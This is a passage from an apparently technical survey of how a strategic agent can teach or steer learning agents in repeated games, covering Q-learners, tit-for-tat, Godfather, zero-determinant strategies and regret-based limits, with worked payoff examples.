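The outcome also depends heavily on the goal the designer gives the planner. In their prisoner's dilemma, the strategic player maximises her own payoff instead of the student's cooperation. She gets him to cooperate while she defects, and her average payoff rises from 0.104 to 0.205. Cooperation falls to 60%, from 95% between two learners. In a game with three players who all want the same thing, replacing one learner with a planner raises everyone's average payoff from 0.159 to 0.240. When the planner's interests are opposed to those of the two learners, each learner's average falls from 0.147 to 0.081.

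Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, extend the planning view to many kinds of adaptive agent, including shoppers who respond to prices and users who respond to recommendations. They treat the agent's current strategy as the state of a system and assume that one move by the controller can shift it to any nearby point. A controller who knows how the system responds can do almost as well as if the agent had been in the best fixed state throughout, with a total shortfall that grows only as the square root of the number of rounds. They also show that some condition of this kind is necessary, since a controller cannot match the results of a state she cannot stay near. Their result does not cover the blind Q-learner, because each round changes only one of his estimates and chance partly decides which.

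### How many steps teaching takes

The 1996 theorem identifies the best policy but gives no formula for how long the lesson will take. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2021) derives such formulas for a more powerful teacher, who sees the student's estimates and his action and then gives him any reward she likes. Teaching ends when he rates the action she wants highest in every situation.

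Their student moves among S situations and has A actions in each. He takes the action he rates highest, except that with probability ε he tries another at random. The number of steps he needs in the hardest case depends on what else the teacher controls:

| What the teacher controls | Expected steps in the hardest case |
|---|---|
| Rewards, situations and the student's actions | S |
| Rewards and situations | S(A − 1) |
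| Rewards, and which of the possible next situations follows | of the order of SAH / (1 − ε)^D |
| Rewards only | of the order of SAH / (p(1 − ε))^D |

H is the number of steps before the student returns to the start, D is the number of steps to the situation that is hardest to reach, and p is the smallest probability of any possible transition.

The first two teachers can place the student in any situation they want. The other two have to lead him there, and in the hardest case a single random action ruins the whole attempt. If he explores 10% of the time, the lesson takes about 3 times as long when the hardest situation is 10 steps away, and about 194 times as long when it is 50 steps away. Zhang and colleagues conclude that students who explore at random are harder to teach. This agrees with the effect of temperature in the 1996 study, although the difficulty there was predicting the student's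 next move. They also prove that finding the shortest lesson for a particular case can be computationally intractable.

The second formula gives a single step for a student with one situation and two actions. This teacher gives him a large reward if he cooperates and a large penalty if he defects. The embedded teacher could also make a blind Q-learner rank cooperation first after one round of the dilemma, but only if her move happened to match his. Her rewards and penalties are also limited to the four payoffs in the table. Zhang and colleagues leave open how long teaching takes when reward size is limited, so their step counts do not apply to teaching through moves.

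### Exact plans for learners who count

For some students, a teacher can compute the best plan exactly. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies count-based learners, whose behaviour depends only on how often the other player has taken each action. One example is a student who always chooses the action that would have earned the most against all the teacher's past moves. The counts are whole numbers, so the planner does not need a grid to approximate them. The student's random choices do not affect the counts, so the teacher can write out her whole sequence of moves before the first round. With the blind Q-learner, she has to watch what he does, because his actions determine which estimate changes.

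One of their games shows why she has to look ahead. The first number in each cell is the teacher's payoff, with 10 standing in for an arbitrarily large number:

| | Student plays left | Student plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher plays up** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Teacher plays down** | 1, just over 1 | 10, 0 |

If the teacher always makes the best reply to the student's next move, she plays down every time. He learns to play left, and she gets 1 a round. If she alternates between up and down, starting with up, he plays right each time she is about to play down. She gets 10 every second round, an average of 5. Playing up earns her slightly less in that round but changes the counts in her favour. In this game she could earn nearly as much by choosing at random, playing up slightly more than half the time, though in other games a planned sequence earns much more than any fixed random mixture.

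To find the best sequence, Ahmadi and colleagues fill in a table with one entry for every combination of counts. Each entry holds the most she can have earned after playing each action that many times. To compute an entry, the program considers each action she might have taken last. It takes the best total before that move, adds what the move would have earned given the student's response to the earlier counts, and keeps the highest result. If she has k actions, the student has n and there are R rounds, the running time is on the order of k²nR^k. With two actions each and 10,000 rounds, that is about 800 million basic steps. A third action for her raises it to about 18 trillion.

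The method can serve a teacher as well as a player who wants to earn money. If the teacher scores 1 whenever the student takes the wanted action and 0 otherwise, the best sequence of moves is the one that gets the student to take that action most often. Even the best sequence may never succeed. A student who always picks the action with the best record against the teacher's past moves will never choose a dominated action, so a teacher who wants the student to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma will always score zero.

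Some count-based students remember only the teacher's last m moves. The teacher can plan against them with a second exact method, whose running time grows linearly with the number of rounds but exponentially with m. With two actions each, 10,000 rounds and a memory of ten moves, it takes around 80 million steps, but a memory of forty makes it impractical. For long memories, Ahmadi and colleagues offer a faster method that secures at least half of the best possible total. It divides the game into blocks of m rounds. Under the best plan, either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks must bring in at least half of the total. The teacher can therefore use every other block to fill the student's memory with moves that make the next block go well. For students with unlimited memory in games with many actions, even roughly approximating the best plan can be intractable.

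All these methods require the teacher to know the learning rule. Ahmadi and colleagues relax this requirement for a teacher who knows only that the student follows one of a short list of rules, each with a memory of m moves. She prepares the best lesson for each rule, tries them out and gradually favours those that work. In a long game, she achieves about half of what she could have if she had known the rule from the start. However, to compare the lessons fairly, she must make the student forget each one before she tries the next. She does this by repeating a neutral move that gives both players a payoff of zero, but the prisoner's dilemma of 1996 has no such move.

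## Rewarding and punishing the student's last move

A student with a memory has too many estimates for the teacher to plan a lesson by the 1996 method. But his memory also makes him easier to influence. If he remembers that he defected just before a bad round, he can learn to connect the two, so the teacher only has to respond consistently to his last move. She needs to know the payoff table and see his moves, but she doesn't need to know his estimates or learning rate. Brafman and Tennenholtz tried this with tit-for-tat, which had done badly with the blind Q-learner. It did very well with the new student, as long as he explored enough.

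### A student who looks ahead

The second student in the 1996 experiments is a Q-learner with memory. In the basic version he remembers what both players did in the last round. That gives four possible situations, and he keeps an estimate for each action in each of them, eight in all. After each round he updates the estimate for the action he took in the situation he was in:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + γ × best estimate in the new situation)

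The new situation is the pair of moves the players have just made, and the best estimate is the higher of the student's two estimates for that situation. The learning rate α is again 0.1. The discount factor γ is now the student's own. It is usually 0.9, so a payoff one round away counts for 90% as much as a payoff now. All estimates start at zero, and the student chooses moves by the Boltzmann rule, as the blind student does.

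Because of the last term, the estimate for defection in the student with memory includes the value of the situation that defection leads to. But if the teacher punishes the blind student a round after he defects, the loss lowers his estimate for whatever he does in that later round.

A punishment affects the student's estimate for defecting only in stages. Suppose he defects while the teacher cooperates. He gets 13, and his estimate for defecting in that situation rises to 1.3. The teacher then defects, and he loses 6 or 13 depending on his move. This lowers one of his two estimates for the situation after a defection, but the other is still zero, so the best estimate there stays at zero. He has to try both actions in that situation, and lose with both, before the loss starts to count against a further defection. The reward for cooperating spreads faster. After he cooperates, the teacher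 cooperates, and he then gets at least 10 from either action, so a single try makes the best estimate positive.

### The decision problem that tit-for-tat creates

Under tit-for-tat, the teacher always repeats the student's last move, which the student remembers. So in any given situation, each of the student's actions always brings the same payoff and leads to the same new situation. The student therefore faces a Markov decision process, with the teacher as a fixed part of the environment. Brafman and Tennenholtz cite a 1992 theorem by Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan that Q-learning finds the best policy in such a process if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation.

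If cooperation is the best policy in this process, tit-for-tat can therefore teach it to a student who explores enough. As before, let a be the student's payoff when both cooperate (10), b when only he does (−13), c when only the teacher does (13) and d when neither does (−6). If he plans to cooperate in all later rounds, his current move affects his payoff only in this round and the next, because after that the teacher will be copying his later cooperation whatever he does now.

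If he defects now, he gains c − a = 3 when the teacher is cooperating and d − b = 7 when she is defecting. In the next round, when he cooperates, he gets b instead of a because she copies his defection. That costs him a − b = 23, which he discounts by γ. Cooperation is the best choice in every situation exactly when this discounted loss is at least as large as either gain:

γ ≥ max(c − a, d − b) / (a − b)

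It is enough to check single defections, since in a discounted problem a longer departure from a policy can pay only if some one-step departure does. For the 1996 payoffs the threshold is 7/23, or about 0.30, and the student's discount factor of 0.9 is far above it. With enough exploration his estimates approach these values:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher about to cooperate** | 100 | 82.3 |
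| **Teacher about to defect** | 77 | 63.3 |

Defection is better by 3 or 7 in a single round, but cooperation is better by 17.7 or 13.7 once the student counts the later loss from defecting.

A less patient student, with a discount factor between about 0.16 and 0.30, might learn only part of the lesson. His best policy is to keep cooperating with a teacher who cooperates, but once both players are defecting, he will not accept the immediate loss of 7 needed to win back her cooperation. If b + c is more than 2a, no discount factor below 1 meets the condition, because a patient student does better by alternating between defection and cooperation than by cooperating steadily.

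### When it worked in 1996

Brafman and Tennenholtz found that cooperation under tit-for-tat rose as a higher temperature made the student's choices more random, reaching almost 100% above a temperature of 3.0. The opposite happened with the blind student. The values in the table are consistent with this result, since a student who has learned them defects at temperature 3 about once in every 366 rounds in which the teacher is about to cooperate. An unexpected defection gives this student another chance to find out what follows a defection, whereas with the blind student it led the teacher to make the wrong move.

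At very low temperatures, tit-for-tat did worse as the teacher than a second Q-learner did. A calculation with the 1996 payoffs shows one way a student that hardly explores can fail to learn steady cooperation. Suppose the student has just cooperated, the teacher is about to copy it, and the student happens to try defection first. It receives 13, so its estimate for defection rises above its untested estimate of zero for cooperation, and it defects again the next time it is in that position. It eventually learns to cooperate once after each defection, which gives it a payoff of −13 but gets the teacher to cooperate again. The student then alternates between the two actions for an average payoff of zero, when steady cooperation would bring it 10.

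The student's estimate for defecting when the teacher is about to cooperate settles at about 6.8, and his estimate for cooperating stays at zero because he has never tried it there. He would try cooperating about once in 870,000 opportunities at temperature 0.5, once in about 940 at temperature 1, and once in 11 at temperature 3.

This also bears on the test with a falling temperature, in which a second Q-learner appeared to teach better than tit-for-tat. Brafman and Tennenholtz attribute this to the student's low temperature during most of the run. A designer who plans to use tit-for-tat therefore does need to know whether the student will keep exploring long enough to discover the pattern.

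Students who remembered more than one round learned less well. Against tit-for-tat, a student needs to remember only his own last move. Brafman and Tennenholtz call anything more an irrelevant attribute, and it slows him down because he has to learn the same lesson separately in situations whose differences don't matter. A student who remembers two rounds can distinguish 16 situations. Only eight of them can recur against tit-for-tat, but that is still twice as many as with a memory of one round. Brafman and Tennenholtz also tried teaching these students with the patient rule, which defects only after two defections in a row. It did much worse than tit-for-tat, though better than a second Q-learner.

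### Predicting success from the payoffs

Brafman and Tennenholtz also looked for a way to predict from the payoff table whether tit-for-tat would work. They reasoned that the early rounds decide the outcome, while the student still takes each action about half the time. The teacher, who copies him, then also cooperates about half the time. If he cooperates now, he gets a or b with equal chances, and in the next round, when she cooperates, he gets a or c. If he defects now, he gets c or d, and then b or d. Ignoring everything after the second round, and multiplying by two to remove the halves, they define the advantage of cooperating as

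DIF = a + b + γ(a + c) − [c + d + γ(b + d)]

and predict success when it is at least zero. For the main 1996 table at γ = 0.9, DIF is 17.7 − (−10.1) = 27.8.

They tested the prediction on a range of payoff tables and discount factors. Each result averaged 100 runs of 10,000 rounds. The student remembered one round, and its temperature fell over time. When DIF was below 0, almost all the cooperation rates were under 20%. When it was above 8, most were over 65%. DIF predicted the cooperation rate poorly when it was between 0 and 8.

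The exact condition determines which policy a student will reach if he explores thoroughly, while DIF estimates which way he will lean before he has learned much. With the main payoffs, DIF is positive whenever the discount factor is above 0.24, but cooperation is the best policy in every situation only from 0.30. A table can therefore have a small positive DIF even though a student who learned perfectly would not always cooperate. The falling temperature may explain other failures when DIF is small and positive, since a student who stops exploring early can settle on the wrong policy even when the condition holds.

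The threshold of 8 also depends on the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies DIF by ten but leaves the best policy the same. In the prisoner's dilemma that Littman and Stone used, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, DIF is only 3.3 at a discount factor of 0.9. That is in the range that was unreliable in the 1996 tests, yet tit-for-tat taught one of their learners almost perfectly. Multiplying their payoffs by 3 would raise DIF above 8 without changing that learner's choices, because it compares its estimates and ignores how far apart they are. A Boltzmann learner does respond to the size of the gap, so the scale of the payoffs matters to it, but only relative to the temperature. The exact condition is a ratio of payoff differences, so a designer can apply it to any payoff table without adjustment.

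### Godfather

In other games, copying the student's last move may not reward or punish the student. Littman and Stone's strategy Godfather generalises tit-for-tat to such games. It looks for a pair of actions that gives each player more than its security level. Godfather plays its half of the pair in the first round and after any round in which the other player played its half. Otherwise it plays whatever holds the other player down to its security level, even if that lowers Godfather's own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma the pair is mutual cooperation and the punishment is defection, so Godfather is tit-for-tat.

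Littman and Stone ran it against the same two Q-learners, and in the same four games, that they used for Bully. These are Godfather's average payoffs:

| Game | Against the learner with memory | Against the learner without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 2.805 | 2.808 |
| Assurance | 2.805 | 1.387 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.947 | 1.383 |
| Chicken | 2.948 | 2.849 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner with memory cooperated about as much as its exploration allowed, defecting by accident in about 5% of rounds. Godfather usually gets 0 in each of those rounds and 5 in the next, because it defects after the learner has gone back to cooperating. Its expected average payoff is therefore 2.9475 per round, almost exactly the measured figure. No other pairing in the experiment reached mutual cooperation in this game.

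The learner without memory can't connect Godfather's response to its own last action, and in most runs the two ended up close to mutual defection. But the results varied a lot between runs, and Littman and Stone note that Godfather sometimes seemed to get this learner to cooperate. In chicken it did so consistently, which surprised them. Their preliminary explanation is a cycle like the one between two memoryless learners in the prisoner's dilemma. Every few dozen rounds the learner tries defecting again, and Godfather's punishment makes it return to cooperating.

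The teacher's choice of strategy also affects the student's payoff in Chicken. Godfather earns 2.95, less than Bully does, but the student also earns about 2.95, compared with 1.5 against Bully. Two Godfather players would also cooperate with each other, while two Bully players would not.

Godfather gives no incentive to a player whose payoff never changes. *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following* (Knobbout and Vreeswijk, 2011) gives an example in which the column player always gets 0, while the row player gets 1 if she correctly anticipates his choice and 0 otherwise. She can't make one action more attractive to him than another. She can guarantee herself an average of 0.5 by choosing at random, and she can do better by adapting if he turns out to favour one column.

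Being able to respond to threats may also make a player worse off. Littman and Stone point out that an agent could sometimes gain by convincing a leader that the agent is too unaware of the effects of its own actions to be worth threatening.

### When the other player is also a teacher

A teacher who only teaches can do badly against another teacher, even when both want the same outcome. If two players use tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first then copies that, and they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts them. If the two want different outcomes, each may keep punishing the other for refusing to comply.

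Crandall and Goodrich (2005), in *Learning to Teach and Follow in Repeated Games*, designed an agent called SPaM that teaches and follows at the same time. SPaM builds on a later version of Godfather, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over their security levels and punishes deviations for a fixed number of rounds. Crandall and Goodrich argue that these punishments can be longer than necessary. A long punishment makes it hard for a learner to tell which of its actions caused it, and most learners remember only the last few rounds. This version of Godfather also doesn't account for how much the punisher loses by punishing.

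SPaM instead tracks each player's "guilt", meaning how much it has profited by departing from the target outcome. In the dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, which is 2 more than the target of 3. SPaM records guilt of slightly more than 2 and defects in the next round. If the other player cooperates in that round, it gets 0, which is 3 below the target, and its guilt is cleared. If it defects again, it gets 1, which is only 2 below the target, so a little guilt remains and the punishment continues. When several actions would punish enough, SPaM usually picks the one that reduces its own payoff least.

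SPaM measures its own guilt by the same rule, and defecting against a guilty player doesn't count as an offence. When one of two SPaM agents defects by accident, it cooperates for a round while the other punishes it, and both then return to the target. Crandall and Goodrich tested this with a 5% chance that any intended action would be switched to its opposite. In the prisoner's dilemma, SPaM averaged nearly 3 a round with a copy of itself and with two kinds of learner. It did less well in a game where punishing a deviation often took two rounds, because all the agents remembered only one round and a student can't learn from a punishment that is longer than its memory.

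SPaM still requires the whole payoff table, and it has no way to settle a conflict with a teacher who has a different target. Knobbout and Vreeswijk also object that the notion of guilt "has little scientific basis" and that the resulting behaviour can be too complicated for the other player to predict. They propose an agent that teaches first and then follows. It starts with a strategy designed for a certain class of students. If its average payoff does not stay close to the best it could earn against that class, it treats the other player as outside the class and switches to adapting. They prove that if one player keeps teaching and the other has switched to following, the two converge to a Nash equilibrium. The case where both players give up teaching at the same moment needs separate treatment.

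Taking turns in this way settles who leads, but it doesn't ensure a good lesson. Knobbout and Vreeswijk's algorithm, which is based on their criterion, teaches equilibria in which each player sticks to one action. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

### Tying the student's payoff to the teacher's

Tit-for-tat also keeps the players' payoffs close. In the 1996 dilemma, their payoffs are equal when they make the same move and differ by 26 when they don't. A teacher who starts by cooperating and then copies the student falls 26 behind each time he switches from cooperation to defection, and makes up the 26 each time he switches back. She is never more than 26 behind, so over a long game their averages are equal whatever he does, and he can raise his own only by raising hers.

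Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that tit-for-tat is one member of a large family with this kind of control. They called them zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof in which a determinant vanishes. Such a strategy enforces a relation of the form

A × (teacher's average payoff) + B × (student's average payoff) + K = 0

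where the teacher picks the constants A, B and K, within limits set by the game, and the relation holds however the student plays. She needs to remember only the last round. For each of its four possible outcomes, she fixes a probability of cooperating next.

This works because her rate of cooperation settles down in a long game. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the difference between her probability of cooperating next and her last move therefore averages zero over the game. If she chooses the four probabilities so that this difference is a fixed multiple of A × (her payoff) + B × (his payoff) + K for each outcome, that expression must also average zero.

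In one of Press and Dyson's examples, the teacher claims three times the student's share. The payoffs are again 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. She wants her gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times his:

| Last round | Her chance of cooperating next | Difference from her last move | (her payoff − 1) − 3 × (his payoff − 1) |
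|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | −4 |
| Only she cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −13 |
| Only he cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the third column is 1/26 of the entry in the fourth, so the average of the fourth column is zero. The student's best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives him about 1.91 a round and the teacher about 3.73. If he always defects, they both end up with 1 a round.

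Press and Dyson also tested whether a student who improves his strategy in small steps would reach full cooperation when the teacher claims five times his gain. He did in every trial, with final average payoffs of 3.94 for her and 1.59 for him, though Press and Dyson did not prove that he always would. Their student changes his four probabilities of cooperating in directions that raise his average payoff, so he already has a good idea of how his strategy affects it. A Q-learner has to discover this from individual rounds. The teacher's mixed responses make that harder than it is against tit-for-tat, because the same action in the same situation does not always lead to the same result.

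Other strategies in the family are closer to rewarding the student. Press and Dyson show that a teacher can fix the student's average payoff at any level between the mutual-defection and mutual-cooperation payoffs. In the same game, if she cooperates with probability 2/3 after both cooperated, 0 after only she did, 2/3 after only he did and 1/3 after neither did, he averages exactly 2 whatever he does. Press and Dyson suggest that she could reward any property of his last 1,000 moves by switching slowly between such strategies, so that the level she sets depends on that property. She has to switch slowly because his payoffs take many rounds to average out to that level. She also gives up control of her own average, which no strategy lets her fix in the prisoner's dilemma.

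A longer memory doesn't help the student escape. Press and Dyson prove that against a teacher who uses only the last round, any strategy with a longer memory gives the same average payoffs as some strategy that uses only the last round. The Q-learners of 1996 therefore had nothing to gain from the extra memory that slowed them down. A student who realises that the teacher might change her strategy, however, can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. But refusing hurts them both, and achieves nothing if she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention.

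### Shorter games and changing conditions

Press and Dyson's results are for endless games without discounting. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) work out exactly which relations a player can enforce when the game has a fixed chance of ending after each round, and how high the chance of continuing must be. The teacher corrects each departure from the relation in later rounds, so she may not have time if the game is likely to end soon. In the example where she claims three times the student's gain, their formula requires a chance of continuing of at least 9/13, or about 69%, so the game must last at least 3.25 rounds on average.

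Equal payoffs are harder to enforce. Dimou and McAvoy prove that no strategy can guarantee them in the prisoner's dilemma if the game may end. Tit-for-tat fails because a student who defects for the first time in the last round stays ahead. The gap becomes negligible in a long game, so it matters little for teaching, which depends more on the student's incentive to cooperate than on exact equality.

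Dimou and McAvoy also prove that if any strategy lets the teacher enforce a relation, she can enforce it by remembering only the student's last move and the odds with which she chose her own. She can find this strategy with linear programming in time polynomial in the number of actions.

McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, extend the approach to games whose payoffs change from round to round. They train an "enforcer" by trial and error, rather than deriving its strategy algebraically, until its payoffs and the other player's satisfy the chosen relation. When trained to equalize payoffs against 100 randomly chosen opponents in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the enforcer learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. In a game with two levels of cooperation, where the milder level is better for both players than the fuller one,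 it learned a strategy against which a selfish opponent does best by cooperating mildly.

They also compared how a selfish learner fares against fixed strategies. Against most strategies, the learner ends up always defecting. Against tit-for-tat, it quickly learns to cooperate, and both players' payoffs rise throughout learning. The win-stay, lose-shift strategy repeats its last action after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. It also leads the learner to cooperate, but more slowly, and the teacher's payoff may fall for a time.

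A strategy that claims more than an equal share works only while the other player gives in. McAvoy and colleagues note that two players who try to extort each other end up defecting, while two players who use fair strategies can sustain cooperation.

In their hardest test, a round of the prisoner's dilemma alternates with stretches in which neither player's actions affect payoffs. The enforcer still needs to remember only one round, because it can use its moves in the empty rounds to carry forward what happened in the last real one. The learner used policy gradient, a standard method that shifts its strategy towards actions that have led to higher payoffs. Over 100 runs, both players' average payoffs rose. In some runs the learner soon reached full cooperation, but in others it made little progress, even though the enforcer had by then made cooperation the most profitable course. McAvoy and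 colleagues attribute these failures to the learner and suggest that a more sophisticated one would do better, but an embedded teacher cannot choose her student's learning method.

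## What can be taught to learners with regret guarantees

A teacher who cannot choose her student's learning method may still know that it has a regret guarantee. Many standard methods ensure that, whatever the other player does, the student earns nearly as much as he would have by always playing the best single action. From this guarantee alone, she can work out how often he can fail to follow a lesson that benefits him and how often he can follow one that doesn't.

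### Regret, swap regret and mean-based learning

Suppose that in round t the teacher plays aₜ and the student plays bₜ, and that u is the student's payoff. His regret after T rounds is

regret = max over b of Σ [u(aₜ, b) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

A learner's regret after T rounds is how much higher his total payoff would have been if he had played the best single action in every round, against the moves the teacher actually made. A no-regret learner's expected regret grows more slowly than T, so his average regret per round goes to zero.

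Swap regret is a stricter measure, because it allows each action its own replacement:

swap regret = max over f of Σ [u(aₜ, f(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

Here f is any rule for replacing one action with another wherever the student played it. In the game with a safe option and two bets, for example, low swap regret means he could not have gained much by betting on I in every round where he played Safe.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, call a learner mean-based if he almost never plays an action that would have earned him much less than another if played in every round so far. More exactly, in a game of T rounds, if the gap between the two totals is larger than γT, he plays the worse action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. The best-known example is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, which applies the Boltzmann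 rule to these totals.

Many common no-regret methods are mean-based, but a mean-based learner can have high regret. A student who always picks the action with the best record is mean-based, and in matching pennies a teacher who works out the student's next move can win every time. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, point out that the same can happen to any learner who never randomises.

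### How often the student can miss the lesson

Suppose the teacher plays a fixed mixture of actions every round, and against it the wanted action earns the student at least κ more, on average, than any other action. If the student plays something else in N rounds, he would have earned at least κN more by always playing the wanted action, so his regret is at least κN. A learner whose regret is at most R can therefore play other actions in at most R/κ rounds. Deng and colleagues use this step to prove their main positive result.

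In the Safe game, a fair coin gives a margin of 0.5. A learner with a regret of at most 300 over 10,000 rounds will therefore bet in at most 600 of them, on average. If his regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for many standard methods, the limit over a million rounds is 6,000 bets, or 0.6% of rounds. The teacher doesn't need to know his temperature, his starting estimates or anything else about how he learns.

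The size of R depends on the method and on the range of the payoffs. EXP3 is a no-regret method for learners who see only the payoff of the action they took. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives its regret bound as √(7Tk ln k) for k actions, T rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1. In the Safe game, where payoffs run from 0 to 5, the bound is about 2,400 over 10,000 rounds, which would allow up to 4,800 misses. Over a million rounds, the limit on misses falls to about 5% of rounds. The bound has to hold against the most hostile opponent, so a student who faces a steady coin may learn much faster.

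### Why the guarantee blocks cooperation

The same reasoning applies to a teacher who wants cooperation in the 1996 dilemma. Cooperating earns the student 3 less than defecting in rounds where the teacher cooperates, and 7 less in rounds where she defects. When he defects, he earns the same as he would by always defecting. His regret is therefore at least three times the number of rounds in which he cooperates, so he cooperates at most R/3 times. If R is 300, he cooperates in at most 100 of 10,000 rounds.

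This limit applies to every teacher, including one who watches the learner's moves and adapts, because a no-regret guarantee holds against any sequence of moves. The guarantee can still leave room for some cooperation early on. Payoffs in the dilemma span 26 points, so the EXP3 regret bound is about 8,100 over 10,000 rounds, which allows up to 2,700 cooperative moves, or 27%. Over a million rounds it allows up to 27,000, or 2.7%.

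The blind Q-learner of 1996 cooperated on nearly every move in games of up to 10,000 rounds, so its regret came close to 30,000 or more. This doesn't contradict the limit, because its learning rule has no regret guarantee. It estimates the value of defection only from the rounds in which it defected, and the teacher chose moves that made those rounds pay poorly. EXP3 has no more information than the Q-learner, but it divides each payoff by the probability with which it chose the action. This gives a rarely chosen action extra weight when it is chosen, so the totals estimate what each action would have earned over all the rounds.

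With three or more actions, low regret protects the student less well. In the example from Long's paper, D always pays 3. U pays 6 when the teacher plays L and 0 when she plays R, while M pays 2 against L and 5 against R. A mixture of U and M dominates D. Suppose the teacher plays L in five ninths of rounds, so that U and M would each average 3⅓. In three of every 23 rounds, she lets the student predict her move, and he averages about 5.56 by playing whichever of U and M pays more. In the other 20 he plays D. His overall average is 3⅓, the same as he would have earned by always playing U or always playing M, so he has no regret even though he plays a dominated action 87% of the time.

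Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) prove in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* that for any arrangement of this kind, there is a no-regret learner that will follow it and switch to an ordinary method if the teacher breaks it. But someone has to build that learner for the purpose. A mean-based learner would soon drop D, because D's total is always behind that of U or M by at least a third of a point per round. A no-swap-regret learner would drop it too, because replacing D with the better of U and M would gain at least a third of a point per round.

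### Counting the teacher's reactions

The Q-learner with memory also has high regret when tit-for-tat teaches him to cooperate, but he is not making a mistake. These are the totals for two simple students who face tit-for-tat for 10,000 rounds, if the teacher begins by cooperating:

| Student | Total payoff | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Always defects | −59,981 | 0 | about 160,000 |

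The cooperator's regret is high because the formula credits constant defection with 13 in every round, as if the teacher would have gone on cooperating. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe this as comparing the player with someone who secretly plays other moves while the opponent responds to the original ones. They propose policy regret instead, which in its simplest form compares his total with what he would have earned if he had really played one action throughout and the opponent had reacted to it:

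policy regret = max over b of Σ uₜ(b, …, b) − Σ uₜ(b₁, …, bₜ)

Here uₜ is his payoff in round t as a function of all his moves so far.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every teacher. A teacher could pick a first move that the learner is likely to make and, if he makes it, punish him forever, whatever he does afterwards. But if she remembers only his last m moves, Arora and colleagues show how to adapt any no-regret method. The learner repeats each action for a batch of more than m rounds and gives the method the batch's average payoff as if it came from a single round. With EXP3, his policy regret over T rounds grows no faster than T to the power 2/3.

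Against tit-for-tat in the 1996 dilemma, a batch of ten cooperative moves has an average payoff of 10 if the previous batch was also cooperative and 7.7 if it was not. A batch of ten defections averages −4.1 after a cooperative batch and −6 otherwise. Cooperation has the higher average in both cases, so tit-for-tat can teach this learner to cooperate, though it could never teach the unmodified method the learner is built on to do so for long.

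A learner cannot always keep both external regret and policy regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an opponent who remembers two rounds. The learner gets ½ for repeating the action he took in the previous two rounds, 1 for switching away from it, and 0 whenever his previous two actions differed. Repeating one action forever is the best he can do, but it leaves him with high external regret because switching in any given round would have given him 1 instead of ½.

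This conflict disappears if both players use no-regret methods that change their strategies slowly, such as multiplicative weights and EXP3. Arora and colleagues prove that each player then also has low policy regret, because neither reacts much to the other's last few moves. A teacher who wants cooperation therefore has to react more sharply than such a learner would.

The policy regret formula compares the student only with someone who repeats a single action. In a dilemma where alternating between cooperation and defection gives a higher payoff than steady cooperation, the student could have no policy regret by this measure and still fail to play the best reply to tit-for-tat. Arora, Dekel and Tewari extend their method to wider comparisons, including a version of swap regret. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) allows comparison with strategies that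 respond to the history of play.

### A teacher who wants payoff for herself

Deng and colleagues prove that a teacher who cares about her own payoff can get arbitrarily close to her Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, as long as none of his actions is weakly dominated. (An action is weakly dominated if some alternative does at least as well whatever she plays.) She starts from her ideal mixed strategy, which may leave him indifferent between actions, and shifts it slightly so that he strictly prefers the one she wants.

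In Conitzer's commitment game, if the row player chooses D with probability ½ + x, she averages 2.5 − x when the student responds as she wants, so giving him a margin of 2x lowers her average by x. A student with regret R responds wrongly at most R/(2x) times, and each wrong response lowers her payoff by 2. Her total shortfall from 2.5 per round is therefore at most xT + R/x, which is smallest when x = √(R/T). With a regret of 300 over 10,000 rounds, she should play D about 67% of the time and is guaranteed an average of at least 2.15. With a regret of 3,000 over a million rounds, she should play it about 55% of the time and is guaranteed at least 2.39. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* proves that a total shortfall of this order, √(RT), is essentially the best that any teacher can guarantee against no-regret learners in general.

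Deng and colleagues also identify three cases in which she can't do better than the Stackelberg value in the long run: the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, the student has low swap regret, or he has only two actions. Low swap regret protects him because, over all the rounds in which he took a given action, that action must be close to a best response to her average play in those rounds. Otherwise he could gain by swapping it for another. So in each such group of rounds she earns about what a fixed mixture would have earned her, which is at most the Stackelberg value. With only two actions, low regret implies low swap regret, so the same limit applies. In the 1996 dilemma, this limit keeps her long-run average at or below −6.

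With three actions she can sometimes do much better. This is the game that Deng and colleagues use, with 0.01 in place of a number that shrinks as the game gets longer. Her payoff comes first:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
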